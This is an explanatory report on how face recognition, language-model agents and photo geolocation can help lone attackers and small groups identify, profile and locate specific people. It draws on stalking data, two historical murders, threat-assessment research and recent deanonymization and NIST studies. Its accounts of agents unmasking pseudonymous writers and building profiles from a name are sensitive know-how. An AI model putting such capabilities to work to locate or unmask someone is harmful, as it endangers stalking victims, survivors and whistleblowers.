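# AI-enabled targeting of specific people by small groups and lone actors

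## How attacks on chosen individuals work, and what made them difficult

Targeting means choosing a specific person and trying to find, follow, threaten or injure them. The person may be a former partner, a judge, a politician, a company executive or a stranger the attacker saw once in the street. Some attackers are lone actors, who plan and carry out an attack or a stalking campaign without direction from an organisation. Others act in small groups of a handful of people, without the resources of a state or a large armed organisation.

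Face recognition, small drones and language models (the systems behind chatbots) are now sold to the public, and each can do part of an attacker's work. Language models can speed up open-source intelligence (OSINT), the collecting and combining of publicly available information. How much each tool helps depends on what was stopping attackers before, which varies considerably between kinds of attacker and victim.

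Targeting differs from a mass attack, in which the attacker tries to hurt whoever is present and doesn't need to find a particular person. It also differs from killings by states, whose intelligence services have paid staff, informants and access to official records, and could find most people long before any of these products existed. Online harassment that stays online can do serious harm, but the harasser never has to learn where the victim is. Harassment can easily move offline, however. Bloomberg Government's *US Marshals Deployments Strain Court Resources as Threats Rise* describes dozens of American judges receiving pizzas at home that they had not ordered, sent to show that the senders knew their addresses.

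### Who attacks chosen people

Stalking is the everyday form of targeting, and partners and former partners account for much of it. The Office for National Statistics, the UK's statistics agency, estimates from a household survey that 3.9% of people aged 16 and over in England and Wales, around 1.9 million, experienced stalking in the year to March 2026. Its *Crime in England and Wales* (2026) puts the figure for the year before at 2.9%, or about 1.4 million. Part of this rise may not be real, because the agency changed its questionnaire at the start of the survey year. It thinks the change probably affected the size of the increase it measured in domestic abuse, which includes stalking by partners and relatives, but its best assessment is that some of that increase is real.

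Police in England and Wales recorded 142,918 stalking offences in the year to June 2026, roughly one for every thirteen people who reported stalking to the survey. The Office for National Statistics (2024) found that 20.2% of women and 8.7% of men had experienced stalking since the age of 16.

American data are older. Morgan and Truman (2022), in *Stalking Victimization, 2019*, put the number of victims at 3.4 million in one year, or 1.3% of people aged 16 or over. The Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Supplemental Victimization Survey (SVS)* page lists 2019 as the latest year of data, so that series cannot show any effect of current AI tools. A separate health survey from 2023 and 2024, summarised in VAWnet's *National Intimate Partner and Sexual Violence Survey* (2025), found that 22.5% of American women had been stalked in their lifetime. The surveys ask different questions, so the national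 rates cannot be compared directly.

Many stalkers already know their victims, which makes the victims easier to find. In the CDC's 2016/2017 *National Intimate Partner and Sexual Violence Survey*, 43.4% of women who had been stalked named a current or former partner as a perpetrator, 40.6% an acquaintance and 18.7% a stranger. (The shares exceed 100% because some women had more than one stalker.) A former partner usually knows the victim's home, workplace, car and relatives, and often a password or two. Practitioners use the term technology-facilitated abuse when such a person uses phones, trackers or accounts to monitor, harass or control the victim.

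The most serious violence often comes from current or former partners. In the year to March 2026, 6.9% of adults experienced abuse by a former partner, up from 5.0%, and 1.5% experienced abuse by a current partner, according to the Office for National Statistics. Police in England and Wales recorded 338 domestic homicides in the three years to March 2025, 28.9% of all homicides with a victim aged 16 or over. The domestic figure also includes killings by parents, children and siblings.

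Public officials face a different group of people, those with a fixation on a public figure or a political grievance. The U.S. Capitol Police, which protects Congress, investigated 14,938 cases in 2025, up from 9,474 in 2024 (*USCP Threat Assessment Cases for 2025*, 2026) and 3,939 in 2017 (*USCP Threat Assessment Cases for 2024*, 2025). These figures count threats and worrying behaviour, and very few of the cases end in an attack. Some of the latest increase may come from a change in definition, since the force now describes its count as covering behaviours and communications, and the Capitol complex as well as people.

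Threats to federal judges have moved less steadily. The U.S. Marshals Service's *Protective Investigations* page lists 564 threats against 396 judges in fiscal year 2025, and 347 threats against 266 judges between 1 October 2025 and 15 June 2026. About one active federal judge in ten received a threat in those eight and a half months. But threats peaked at 630 in 2023, and the number of investigations fell from 1,362 in 2022 to 807 in 2025. Inkstick's *Deep Dive*, citing the judiciary's budget papers, reports that incidents the marshals class as significant rose by 57% in 2025. Whether the danger to judges appears to be growing therefore depends partly on which measure is used.

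Criminal groups also target specific people, usually for money, through crimes such as kidnapping for ransom, contract killing, and extortion of people known to be rich. Their share of attacks on chosen individuals is hard to estimate because neither the stalking surveys nor the threat counts report these cases separately.

### Five conditions, and why the scarcest one matters

An attack on a chosen person succeeds only if several things happen in order. Somebody must want to harm that person, decide to act on the wish, find the person, get within reach, and then cause the harm. The expected number of people harmed over some period can therefore be written as a product:

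E = I × a × l × r × h

Here I is a number of people, and the other four terms are shares between 0 and 1. Each share applies only to the people who have met the condition before it, so the terms can be multiplied without assuming that the conditions are independent. The values below are invented.

| Term | Meaning | Invented value | Most that a tool could multiply harm by through this term alone |
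|---|---|---|---|
| I | People who want to harm a particular person | 1,000 | No fixed limit |
| a | Share of them who decide to act | 0.05 | 20 |
| l | Share of those acting who find the person | 0.8 | 1.25 |
| r | Share of those who find the person and then get within reach | 0.3 | 3.3 |
| h | Share of those within reach who cause injury | 0.5 | 2 |

Of the 1,000 people with the intent, 50 act, 40 find their target, 12 get within reach and 6 cause injury. Suppose a new search tool raises l, the share of those who act who find their target, from 0.8 to 0.95. The number of people harmed becomes 1,000 × 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.3 × 0.5, or about 7.1. One more victim is a serious matter, but the increase is about 19%. Even a perfect search tool could not add more than 25%, because 80% of those who act already find their target.

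Suppose another 1,000 would-be attackers have targets who are hard to find, such as people who have moved away from a violent partner, officials whose addresses are off the public record, or people who write under a pseudonym. If l is 0.02 and everything else is unchanged, only one attacker in the group finds the target, and the expected harm is 0.15 people, or one victim for about every seven such groups. If a tool raises l to 0.40, the expected harm becomes 3. The same kind of tool has multiplied the expected harm by 20 for people who had relied on being hard to find.

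Uplift is how much a tool increases a person's chance of succeeding. For someone who has already decided to act, that chance is l × r × h. The tool raises it from 12% to about 14% in the first group and from 0.3% to 6% in the second. An average over both groups would hide the second increase almost entirely, since there are usually far more victims whose attackers know where they live. A tool matters most where it removes the condition that was holding attackers back, so a single figure for the uplift from face recognition or a chatbot is not very informative unless we know which victims' attackers it covers.

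The factor of 20 could be wrong for at least two reasons. Attackers who can find someone only with a tool's help may be less competent or less determined than those who managed without it. In that case r and h would fall as l rose, and the factor would be too high. It could also be too low, because some people who want to do harm presumably give up when the search looks hopeless, and an easier search would raise a as well as l. E leaves out a good deal of harm too, since a stalking victim can live in fear for years without being physically injured.

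In the first example, a is the smallest share, at 0.05, so anything that persuades more people to act, or dissuades them, has more room to change the outcome than any improvement in searching.

### Finding people before AI

Finding a stranger did not have to wait for AI. Two American murders, ten years apart, show what it used to take.

In July 1989, a man shot and killed Rebecca Schaeffer, a 21-year-old television actress, at the door of her apartment building in Los Angeles. He had been obsessed with her for two years, sending her letters and trying to visit her, the Los Angeles Times (1991) reported when a judge convicted him. He did not know her address, but a magazine article about an earlier attack on another actress taught him that he could hire someone to get it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Suspect on Tape Tells of Actress's Last Words*. About six weeks before the murder,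 he took a signed publicity photograph to a detective agency in Arizona and said that Schaeffer was an old friend to whom he wanted to send a gift.

The agency charged the killer $250, and its contact in California got the address from driver's licence records. The Los Angeles Times' *Public Records Led Suspect to Actress-Victim* reported that these records were open to the public for as little as $1. Applicants had to state their reason, and staff were supposed to turn away anyone who seemed likely to harass or harm the person, but officials conceded that people could lie. Even with the address, the killer seems to have been unsure of the exact building. Neighbours said he had shown them her photograph and asked where she lived.

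The Schaeffer case fits the second group in the worked example. Once her attacker had her address, very little could stop him, since she answered her own door. The Los Angeles Times (2024) recounted that he had also tried to find several other young celebrities but managed to locate only Schaeffer.

Amy Boyer, killed in New Hampshire in October 1999, was not famous. Her killer ordered her personal information through the website of a data broker, a company that gathers and sells personal records. The U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire lists the orders in *Remsburg v. Docusearch et al* (2002): $20 for her date of birth, $45 for her social security number, $30 for her home address and $109 for her place of work. He paid the last fee twice and got one refund when the first search failed. The orders cost $204 after the refund and took 41 days, from 29 July to 8 September.

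The man who shot Boyer had given the broker a home address for her on the second day. Her workplace took the longest to find. The broker got it through a subcontractor, who telephoned Boyer and lied about who she was and why she was calling. Five weeks later, the man drove to the workplace and shot Boyer as she left. Finding a target therefore means knowing a place where the person will be, which takes more than having an address on paper.

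The broker did not know why its customer wanted the information. When the family sued, the state's highest court held in *Helen Remsburg, Administratrix Of The Estate Of Amy Lynn Boyer V. Docusearch* (Dalianis, 2003) that an investigator or broker owes a duty of reasonable care to the person whose information it sells, because stalking is a foreseeable result of such sales. The court added that this holds especially where the seller knows neither the client nor the client's purpose. Legislators have also restricted some of the records involved.

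The baseline for uplift, at least for targets like these two, is a few hundred dollars and about six weeks. A tool that finds an address in minutes saves that money and time, and it also removes the people the attacker had to go through. Those people failed to prevent either murder, but they could have asked questions, and after Schaeffer's death the detective agency called the police to say who had come to see them. How often such searches failed is unknown, because would-be attackers who gave up left no court files.

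### What the Secret Service learned about attackers of public figures

The best-known evidence on intent and the decision to act comes from the Exceptional Case Study Project of the US Secret Service, which protects the president. In KUNC's *Fame Through Assassination* (2011), the psychologist Robert Fein recalls that the project began after four cases that alarmed the agency but that the public mostly never heard about. Between 1992 and 1997, Fein and the agent Bryan Vossekuil examined all 83 people known to have attacked, or come close to attacking, a prominent public figure in the United States since 1949. They gathered court, medical and social service records on each person and interviewed 24 of them.

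The 83 people carried out 74 attacks and near-lethal approaches, or about three every two years. *Protective Intelligence and Threat Assessment Investigations* (Fein and Vossekuil, 1998) reports that 67 acted alone and 16 in groups. The targets were presidents in 25 cases, other people under Secret Service protection in 14, film, sports and media celebrities in another 14, judges in four, and business executives in three.

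The people Fein and Vossekuil studied fitted no single profile. They were aged 16 to 73, almost half had attended college or graduate school, and few had been arrested for violent crime. Many had been in contact with mental health services at some point, but serious mental illness rarely explained the attack, and most of those who were ill could still plan. The study identified eight motives, including notoriety, revenge for a perceived wrong, a wish to die or to be locked up, a special relationship with the target, and money. Purely political motives were uncommon. More than half had gone through a major upheaval in the year before, such as a bereavement or the loss of a job.

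None of the 43 people who carried out an attack had sent a direct threat to the target beforehand, and fewer than a tenth of the 83 people studied had threatened either the target or the police. Yet about two-thirds had said or written something that suggested they were considering an attack, usually to relatives, friends or colleagues, or in a diary. Boyer's killer, who was not part of the study, kept a website with references to stalking and killing her. The thousands of cases that police open each year over menacing messages are therefore a poor guide to who will attack, although Fein and Vossekuil add that a prompt response to threats may have stopped some people from going further.

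This work led to threat assessment, the professional practice of judging from behaviour whether someone is moving towards violence against a target. It is based on the observation that these attacks took weeks, months or years to develop and involved steps that other people could notice.

The project studied 83 cases but had no comparison group of people with the same grievances and losses who never attacked anyone, so it could not show how much any of these traits raises the risk. It also stops in 1996 and covers only prominent targets. Fein and Vossekuil thought the approach would carry over to stalking and domestic violence, which also involve planned attacks on chosen people, but the project did not test this. At least one finding may be out of date. The FBI agent Molly Amman and a co-author looked at 56 attacks on American public figures between 1995 and 2015 and found that a desire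 for fame was almost absent, though the co-author, writing for the security company Ontic, calls this result only suggestive.

Many attackers in the Secret Service study had considered more than one target. They often settled on the one they had an opportunity to attack, or dropped one they thought they could not approach. Schaeffer's killer did much the same. Some attackers' choice of victim therefore depends on who they can find, so hiding one person well may shift the danger to someone easier to find.

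## Language models that gather scattered public information about a person

The killers in the 1989 and 1999 cases both paid someone else to do the searching. A good deal of information about most people is public but scattered across places such as staff pages, race results, relatives' photo albums and years of forum comments under a nickname. This scattering gives people a protection that researchers call practical obscurity, because finding and combining the pieces takes so much skilled work that hardly anyone will do it for an ordinary target.

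Scattered information could identify people before language models existed. The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney showed that postcode, date of birth and sex together single out 87% of Americans. In 2008 Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov matched supposedly anonymous film ratings that Netflix had released to public profiles on a film website. But Lermen, Swanson and colleagues explain in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) that such attacks needed either data already in tables or many hours of an investigator's time. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026), Ko, Jeong and colleagues likewise describe the need for expertise, purpose-built algorithms and manual checking as a practical barrier that protected people.

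A language model with web search makes this work cheaper. It can read ordinary prose, pick out details that narrow down who the writer could be, search for those details and compare the people it finds. Developers use the term "agent" for a model that carries out a series of steps like this on its own. Lermen and colleagues stress that their models used the same clues a skilled investigator would notice, but at far lower cost. If so, this mainly helps attackers who lacked the skill, money or patience to investigate.

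### Putting names to pseudonymous writers

Deanonymization means linking a pseudonymous account or record to a real person. Unmasking people who are hiding their identity harms them, and researchers usually cannot check whether they have named the right person. Lermen and colleagues therefore began with 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, whose profiles linked to their LinkedIn pages (public CVs). Software summarised what each user had written and removed names, account handles and web links, but kept institutions, interests and general facts such as age group. An agent with web access then had to identify the writer. The researchers describe the agent only in outline and did not publish its instructions.

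Of 338 people, the agent named 226 correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no name for 86. The researchers do not account for the remaining person. Each attempt cost $1 to $4 and took minutes, while a human investigator might have needed hours.

The agent correctly identified 226 of the 338 targets, a recall of 67%. It made 251 identifications in all, so its precision, the share of identifications that were correct, was 90%, and one name in ten belonged to somebody with no connection to the account. Recall measures how likely the people in the test were to be exposed, while precision measures how far anyone could trust a name the agent produced. A method can usually trade one for the other. If it answers only when the evidence is very strong, it names fewer wrong people but also finds fewer of the right ones.

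Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that the 67% figure would be too high for most real pseudonymous accounts. Someone who links an account to a CV has little reason to write carefully, so their comments are likely to mention jobs, projects and places that someone hiding their identity would leave out, and those details remain after the link is removed. The researchers argue that the rate of wrong names should carry over to real accounts better than recall does, because a cautious method can decline to guess when a profile is harder to identify.

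Results also depended on what people wrote about. In a test with 25 academics on Reddit, the agent named 13 correctly and 5 wrongly. Among 36 people who had asked for advice on a forum about software careers, it named 9 correctly and 1 wrongly. Many of the comments on the careers forum were too generic to identify anyone once direct identifiers were removed.

One experiment did involve people whose identities someone had tried to hide. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had published 125 interviews with scientists about their use of AI, with some identifying details removed. The researchers ran their agent on the 33 interviews in which scientists discussed their past research. It offered 11 names, and after comparing each transcript with the scientist's public record, the researchers judged 9 right and 2 wrong. Nobody has confirmed the 9, and Lermen's plain-language summary of the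 work, *Large-Scale Online Deanonymization with LLMs*, repeats the caveat that there is no ground truth. The summary also gives the result as 9 of 125, or 7%, which is a fairer guide to the risk to all participants than 9 of 33.

### Larger galleries and people who are not in them

When an agent searches the open web, it is hard to tell how much the model contributes beyond the search engine. Lermen and colleagues therefore also ran matching tests on a fixed gallery, the set of profiles being searched. They compared a method built on language models with an adaptation of the 2008 Netflix attack, which scores two profiles by the attributes they share and gives rare attributes more weight.

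| Matching test | Profiles in the gallery | Recall of the older method at 99% precision | Recall with language models at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn pages to Hacker News accounts | About 89,000 | 0.1% | 45.1% |
| Reddit users' comments in one film forum to their comments in others | 9,781 | 0% | 2.8% |
| Reddit users' older comments to their comments at least a year later | 10,000 | Close to 0% | About 33% |

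The LinkedIn test involves matching a known person to an online account. A stalker would probably want to do this to find an account the person has not told them about. All 987 targets had advertised the link themselves, so the caution about recall applies here too.

The low figure for film discussions varied greatly with how much a person had written. At 90% precision, the method found the match for 3.1% of users who had mentioned only one film in both places and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

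The task became gradually harder as the number of candidate accounts grew. In the LinkedIn test, recall at 90% precision fell from 68% with 1,000 candidates to 55% with 89,000. Lermen and colleagues extrapolate that it would be about 45% with a million.

In all of these tests every target had a match in the gallery. Many real targets have no second account, and then any name the method produces is wrong. Precision therefore depends on π, the share of targets who have a match:

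precision = πT / (πT + πM + (1 − π)F)

A matching method's precision, the share of its identifications that are correct, depends on how many targets have a match to find. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a method picks the right account for 50% of people who have a match (its recall), picks the wrong account for another 5% of them, and names somebody for 5% of people who have no match. If everyone has a match, precision is 0.5 / 0.55, or 91%. If only one target in ten has a match, then out of 1,000 targets the method names 50 people correctly, 5 wrongly among those with a match and 45 wrongly among the other 900. Precision falls to 50%, although the method's recall and error rates are the same.

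A stricter threshold can restore precision but lowers recall. Lermen and colleagues estimate that their method would still find at least 9% of matchable people at 90% precision if only one target in 10,000 had a match. This estimate holds only if the strict threshold produces almost no false matches, and they tested too few accounts without a match (5,000) to establish that. A single false match among those accounts would mean a false-match rate of 0.02%, which would reduce precision to about 4%.

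### Newer models, and identities that nobody asked for

Models have improved since those experiments. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) tested models on 822 people whose identities were known because they had introduced themselves on a Reddit forum where users take questions from the public. A language model wrote an imaginary interview with each person based on their public web pages, and reviewers removed direct identifiers. Wen and Li then told 15 configurations of commercial and freely available models to identify the speakers, and blocked search results from the forum. The five best configurations correctly identified 47% to 48% of the speakers, with average times from 41 seconds to just over four minutes.

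Two of those five used open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. A company that offers a chatbot can refuse requests or review how people use it, but it can't do either when people run a copy of the model themselves.

The models' confidence ratings were also a fairly good guide to which answers were right. For the six strongest configurations, 18% to 45% of all proposed names were right, compared with 89% to 97% of the names marked high-confidence. A user who kept only the high-confidence names would discard nearly all of the wrong answers, along with some correct ones.

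On a subset of 143 interviews, an OpenAI model from April 2025 named 42% of the speakers and one from July 2026 named 95%. The older model was small and cheap, so the gap reflects differences in size as well as release date. Even after software masked names and other obvious identifiers in these interviews, at least one model identified the speaker in 85% of them.

Wen and Li also examined all 1,250 real interviews that Anthropic had published, which cover scientists, creative workers and the general workforce, and could verify matches for only 43, or 3.4%. The true share may be higher, because they used a smaller model for this and counted only matches that survived several rounds of checking. But the people behind the 822 invented interviews had all chosen to publicise themselves, and the gap between 48% and 3.4% is a reason not to treat any of these test scores as the risk to the average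 person.

Ko and colleagues tested agents on older kinds of records. In one experiment, they put the records of 1,000 Netflix users in a pool and gave the agent a few of one user's ratings, with deliberate errors in the scores and dates. With only two ratings, the better of two models identified the right user 79.2% of the time, compared with 56.0% to 60.2% for the 2008 method. The other model succeeded 53.3% of the time, and its results varied widely between runs, so the advantage did not hold for both models. With four or more ratings, all the methods did well.

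The researchers also took 40 search histories from a collection that the internet company AOL released in 2006, choosing ones that kept returning to the same places, jobs or interests. For 10 of them, an agent worked out an identity that the researchers could confirm. Identifying someone this way also links them to any searches they made about illness, debt or a family crisis. The agent identified only one person from 30 ordinary ChatGPT conversations, which came from the researchers' own group and had names masked.

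The same researchers found that a model may connect records to people without being asked. They gave agents two small invented tables, one anonymous and one not, with one person appearing in both, and asked for a routine business analysis. One model linked that person's records in 70% to 80% of cases, and another did so in 0% to 25%. This matters little for attackers, who already intend to identify someone, but it makes misuse harder to spot because a request that leads to an identity can look like ordinary office work.

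### Building a profile from a name

Many attackers already know their target's name and want to know more. *Profiling for Pennies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts what they can learn into three tiers. The top tier holds facts that a search engine finds directly, such as an email address. The second holds facts that a reader could infer from a single text, such as the writer's city or approximate age. The deepest holds patterns that appear only when someone combines several sources, such as a weekly routine. The sixty people surveyed for the paper rated the deeper tiers as more invasive, but they disagreed sharply about whether investigating public information invades privacy at all.

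Chen and colleagues built an agent to measure this exposure and ran it on 30 consenting researchers who had published at a computer science conference. The agent started with only a name and an employer. Chen and colleagues summarise the result as more than 90% factual accuracy within 10 minutes for under $3, but they do not report a run that meets all three conditions. The cost figure comes from a run with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was 93% accurate but took about 21 minutes per person. A run with OpenAI's GPT-4o was 92% accurate and took about five minutes, but the model refused to work on 30% of the targets.

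Human analysts given the same task took about 18 minutes per person and found 15 facts, all correct. The agent's 21-minute run produced 96 facts, roughly six times as many, though about seven would have been false. The agent's advantages for an attacker are that it is cheap, requires no skill and can work on many people at once.

An unusually large amount of information about conference authors is public, and Chen and colleagues describe them as close to a worst case. Their second study recruited 30 volunteers with varied jobs, ages and backgrounds, who each checked their own profile. The agent found about 68 facts per person in six minutes, and the volunteers confirmed 92% of them. This result is more useful for judging the risk to people in general, although people who volunteer for a privacy audit may also be unrepresentative.

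One volunteer's profile included a regular weekly journey between two cities, the location of the family home and an estimate of income. No single post had revealed any of these, and the volunteer confirmed that they were correct. The defences that Chen and colleagues tried, including instructing the model to refuse such work, had almost no effect.

### Location records without names

Companies collect location data from phone apps, and data brokers sell it with the names removed. Thees, Müller and Templ (*Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification*, 2026) tested whether an AI agent could identify the people in such data. They recruited 43 people in Switzerland and created three weeks of artificial location records for each, centred on the person's real home and any workplace. The agent could use only what was openly available on the web.

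The agent correctly named 18 of the 43 (42%), at an average of $2.24 and 17 minutes each, and gave one wrong name. The researchers had established by hand that 25 of the 43 were identifiable from public sources, and the agent found 72% of these. A 2007 study with real records from 172 drivers named about 5% of them using an online telephone directory.

The attacker in this test starts with a movement record and uses it to find a name. Someone looking for a particular person would first need to obtain records that include that person. But the test does show that a broker's file records the movements of identifiable people, even when the broker describes it as anonymous. Of the 43 participants, 17 already had both their name and home address on ordinary websites, and people with a larger public footprint were easier to identify.

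The sample was small, the records were artificial and covered one country with good public registers, and each case ran only once. Real records are messier, which would make the task harder, but they also include visits to clubs, gyms and friends, which could make it easier.

### Working out where someone took a photograph

A photograph can reveal where it was taken even when the file contains no coordinates. For *Doxing via the Lens* (2025), Luo, Lu and colleagues took 500 photographs in California that imitate what people post online, including selfies and pictures at private homes. They compared how well the photographs could be located by 13 models and by 268 people who could search the web but had little experience of the task. The models that reason step by step placed about 12% of the photographs within 564 metres of the true location, the distance California's privacy law uses to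 define a precise location. The human participants did so about half as often. Pictures taken at homes were considerably harder to locate than pictures of people in public places.

Later tests found higher accuracy, though they used different photographs and a wider distance threshold. Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026, *Not Where You Think*) tested two models on 525 ordinary outdoor pictures from around the world, excluding famous landmarks and anything that states the location outright. The better model placed 26% of them within 1 kilometre and 58% within 25 kilometres, at about $0.17 a picture. When the researchers altered a few small, distinctive details in each picture, the share placed within 1 kilometre fell to about 4%.

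The most recent figures come from *Where or Who?* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which tested two current general-purpose models on 4,536 pictures from the photo-sharing site Flickr. The models placed 24% and 17% of the pictures within 1 kilometre of where they were taken. On street-level pictures, they named the right country 66% and 58% of the time.

Jiang and colleagues also found a flaw in older comparisons. In four of the five standard test sets, between 56% and 98% of the test pictures came from photographers whose other pictures were in the data that specialised location programs learn from or search, so those programs were partly recognising the photographer. When the researchers removed this overlap, three specialised programs' accuracy at naming the country fell by 27 to 39 percentage points, and the two general-purpose models moved from behind the leaders to the top. The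 earlier rankings had made the risk appear to lie with specialist software, but the strongest performers were products that anyone can use.

A circle with a radius of 564 metres covers one square kilometre, and one with a radius of 1 kilometre covers about three. In a town, either can contain thousands of homes. But the tests give the model only one picture, and Luo and colleagues point out that knowing something about the person would make the problem worse. A former partner who recognises a city, or knows that the victim has a sister there, needs much less from the photograph than a stranger does.

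### From a profile to a person at a place

None of these researchers tried to reach a target in the physical world, and the tests stop at different distances from it.

| Study | What the attacker starts with | What the attacker ends with |
|---|---|---|
| Lermen and colleagues | Pseudonymous writing, or a known person's public CV | A name, or the person's other account |
| Wen and Li | An interview without names | A name |
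| Chen and colleagues | A name and an employer | A long list of facts, some about habits |
| Thees and colleagues | Location records without a name | A name to attach to the records |
| Shi and colleagues | One photograph | An area in which somebody took it |

A profile describes a person's past and may be out of date. Public pages often stay online for years after people change jobs or move, and a photograph shows where somebody was on one occasion. Chen and colleagues counted a fact as correct if it was true of the person, even if it could not be used to predict where the person would be on a given day. Facts about routine come closest to what the killer in the 1999 case kept paying for, and the volunteer's weekly journey suggests that an agent can sometimes find them. How often agents find them is unknown, because Chen and colleagues did not count these facts separately.

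Errors can also endanger other people, including those who have never posted anything. Unlike a researcher, an attacker has no answer key to check the model's result against. Wen and Li found that when the right person appeared in the search results but the model still chose someone else, 82% of the time it named a specific individual who had nothing to do with the interview. A stalker who knows the victim would probably notice such a mistake, but someone enraged by an anonymous account has never seen its owner and may confidently go to a stranger's home.

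The tools add little for many likely targets. Politicians, judges and executives work at known places and often appear on published schedules. Some people are so widely documented that models can identify them from memory. Three open-weight models in Wen and Li's test named 15% to 28% of the speakers without web search. Better search also adds little for attackers who are the victim's former partners, since they mostly know where the victim lives, although it may still turn up relatives, habits or a second address that they did not know about.

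The low price could also matter for attackers who, like many in the Secret Service's study, have not settled on one victim. At a few dollars and some minutes per person, an attacker could research everyone on a list. Someone who was once left off the list because their public information was hard to gather might now be the easiest target on it. No study has tested whether attackers behave this way.

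### Who becomes easier to find

Exposure increases most for people whose safety depends on keeping their name separate from things like an account, a story or a new home. Lermen and colleagues list activists, abuse survivors and whistleblowers among those who rely on anonymity. Someone who wrote about an abusive former partner or criticised a violent group under a nickname could reasonably assume that nobody would spend days identifying them. That assumption is now much less safe, particularly for anyone who has written a lot under one name or has an unusual combination of job, place and interests. Lermen suggests that pseudonymous writers ask whether a team of smart investigators could identify them from their posts and, if so, assume that a model can too.

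The risk to people who have moved to escape somebody is harder to assess, because no test covers them. The closest is the LinkedIn experiment, in which the attacker knows the person and looks for an account under another name. Its targets had not tried to hide, and its result would be far too high for someone who has closed old accounts and writes nothing that resembles their earlier posts. Such a person may still appear in a photograph a friend posts online or on a new employer's website.

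Being careful about what they post protects people only partly. In Chen and colleagues' second study, three-quarters of the volunteers found information about themselves that someone else had published without their consent, and all of them said they had no control over it. Universities, employers and clubs had put much of it online for ordinary reasons, at a time when a stranger would have needed hours to connect one page with another.

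## Face recognition and the naming of strangers

Face search can identify a person from only a photograph, whereas investigating someone with a language model requires a name, some writing or a record to start from. The search compares the photograph with a large collection of faces to find other pictures of the same person, and the web pages that carry those pictures often give a name. This matters most for people whom an attacker knows only by sight, and for people who have moved away or changed their name but still look the same.

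### How software compares two faces

Face recognition software finds the face in a picture and feeds it to a neural network, a program that turns it into a list of numbers called a template. Developers train the network on very large numbers of photographs of known people, adjusting it until two pictures of the same person produce similar templates and pictures of different people produce dissimilar ones. A template typically contains a few hundred numbers, none of which measures a simple feature such as the width of a nose.

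A common way to compare two templates, x and y, is cosine similarity:

s = (x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + … + xₙyₙ) / (|x| × |y|)

Here |x| is the square root of the sum of the squares of the numbers in x. The score is 1 when the two lists are proportional to each other and falls as they diverge. In an invented example with lists of only three numbers, suppose a new photograph gives (0.9, 0.1, 0.4). A person in the gallery with the template (0.8, 0.2, 0.5) scores 0.98 against it, and one with (0.1, 0.9, 0.3) scores 0.32. Whoever runs the system sets a threshold, the lowest score that counts as a match. With a threshold of 0.6, the search returns only the first person.

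The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the best-known public tests of face recognition software. Its *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) warns that similarity scores are not probabilities, so a score of 0.98 does not mean a 98% chance that two pictures show the same person. Each developer also uses its own scale.

### Missed matches and false matches

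NIST measures two kinds of error in searches of a gallery. The false negative identification rate is the share of searches for people who are in the gallery that fail to return them at or above the threshold, so a rate of 5% means a recall of 95%. The false positive identification rate is the share of searches for people who are not in the gallery that return somebody anyway.

As in the account-matching tests, a higher threshold means fewer wrong matches but more missed ones. An airline that boards passengers by face needs a high threshold, because nobody checks each result. Police investigators have traditionally used no threshold. Their software returns a fixed number of the most similar faces, however low their scores, and a person looks through them. If the person in the photograph is not in the gallery, every face on that list is wrong.

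Someone scrolling through the results of a public face search is in much the same position as the investigator. The software's ranking matters less than whether the right face is on the list and whether the user can recognize it. Recognizing it is much easier for the target's former partner than for a stranger.

### Results on posed photographs

The best published results come from police mugshots. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2021), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2*, searched a gallery containing one photograph of each of 12 million people. With no minimum match score, the most accurate algorithm ranked the right person first in all but about 0.1% of searches. When the researchers set a minimum score that allowed false matches in only one search in a thousand, the two best algorithms missed 3% to 5% of the people they should have found, and the other leading ones missed more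 than 8%.

Later results on mugshots are similar. Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test* gives the best result in February 2023 as 99.88% correct, again with a gallery of 12 million. ID Tech's *NIST’s Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) reports miss rates of 0.10% to 0.15% for the leading companies when one search in a thousand returns a false match. Those rates would be at least 20 times lower than the 2021 result at the same setting, but they almost exactly match the 2021 result without a threshold, so ID Tech may have confused the two settings.

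Companies still enter new versions, and IDEMIA Public Security (2026), which sells such systems, announced in August that its algorithm achieved top performance in the latest round. But the miss rate without a threshold seems to have stayed near one in a thousand for several years, so there is little left to gain on good portraits. Grother and colleagues attribute most of the remaining errors to ageing, facial injuries and poor pictures.

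Ageing offers little protection. The same researchers took the earliest photographs of 3.1 million adults and searched them with 10.3 million newer ones, taken up to 18 years later. The best algorithms made fewer errors after 18 years than middling ones made after four. When somebody moves to escape a violent partner, that partner usually has plenty of clear photographs of them, and a new employer's staff page may well carry a posed portrait. The search may therefore run under conditions close to the best for the software.

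### Distant, angled and blurred faces

Strangers in the street look down or sideways, they move, and a camera may record their faces with very few pixels. Face recognition software that is almost perfect on mugshots can do badly on such pictures. In the 2021 tests, error rates often exceeded 20% on photographs from self-service travel kiosks, where the camera cut off part of the face or the traveller was looking down.

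Recent software recognises unposed faces much better than software from 2015 did. Hom, Grother and Ngan (2025), in *NIST Face in Video Evaluation (FIVE)*, tested 31 algorithms from 11 developers on video of people who were mostly not trying to be recognised. They compared the best result in each setting with the best from a 2015 test on the same footage.

| Setting | People in the gallery | False matches allowed | Best miss rate, 2015 | Best miss rate, 2024 |
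|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boarding gate | 48,000 | 1 | 9% | Under 0.5% |
| Luggage area | 4,800 | 1 | 45% | Under 0.5% |
| Public space | 4,800 | 10 | 26% | 1% |
| Sports arena | 480 | 200 | 24% | 3% |
| Airport concourse | 48,000 | 10 | 35% | 5% |
| Television news footage | 935 | 100 | 62% | 20% |

The television test is probably the closest to a search of the web. The galleries in the other settings mostly held good still photographs, but in this test both the search images and the gallery images were uncontrolled, and people often had their heads turned. The best algorithm missed one person in five in a gallery of fewer than a thousand people. A public face search uses a gallery many times larger. But a person may appear on the web in dozens of pictures, and a searcher needs to find only one.

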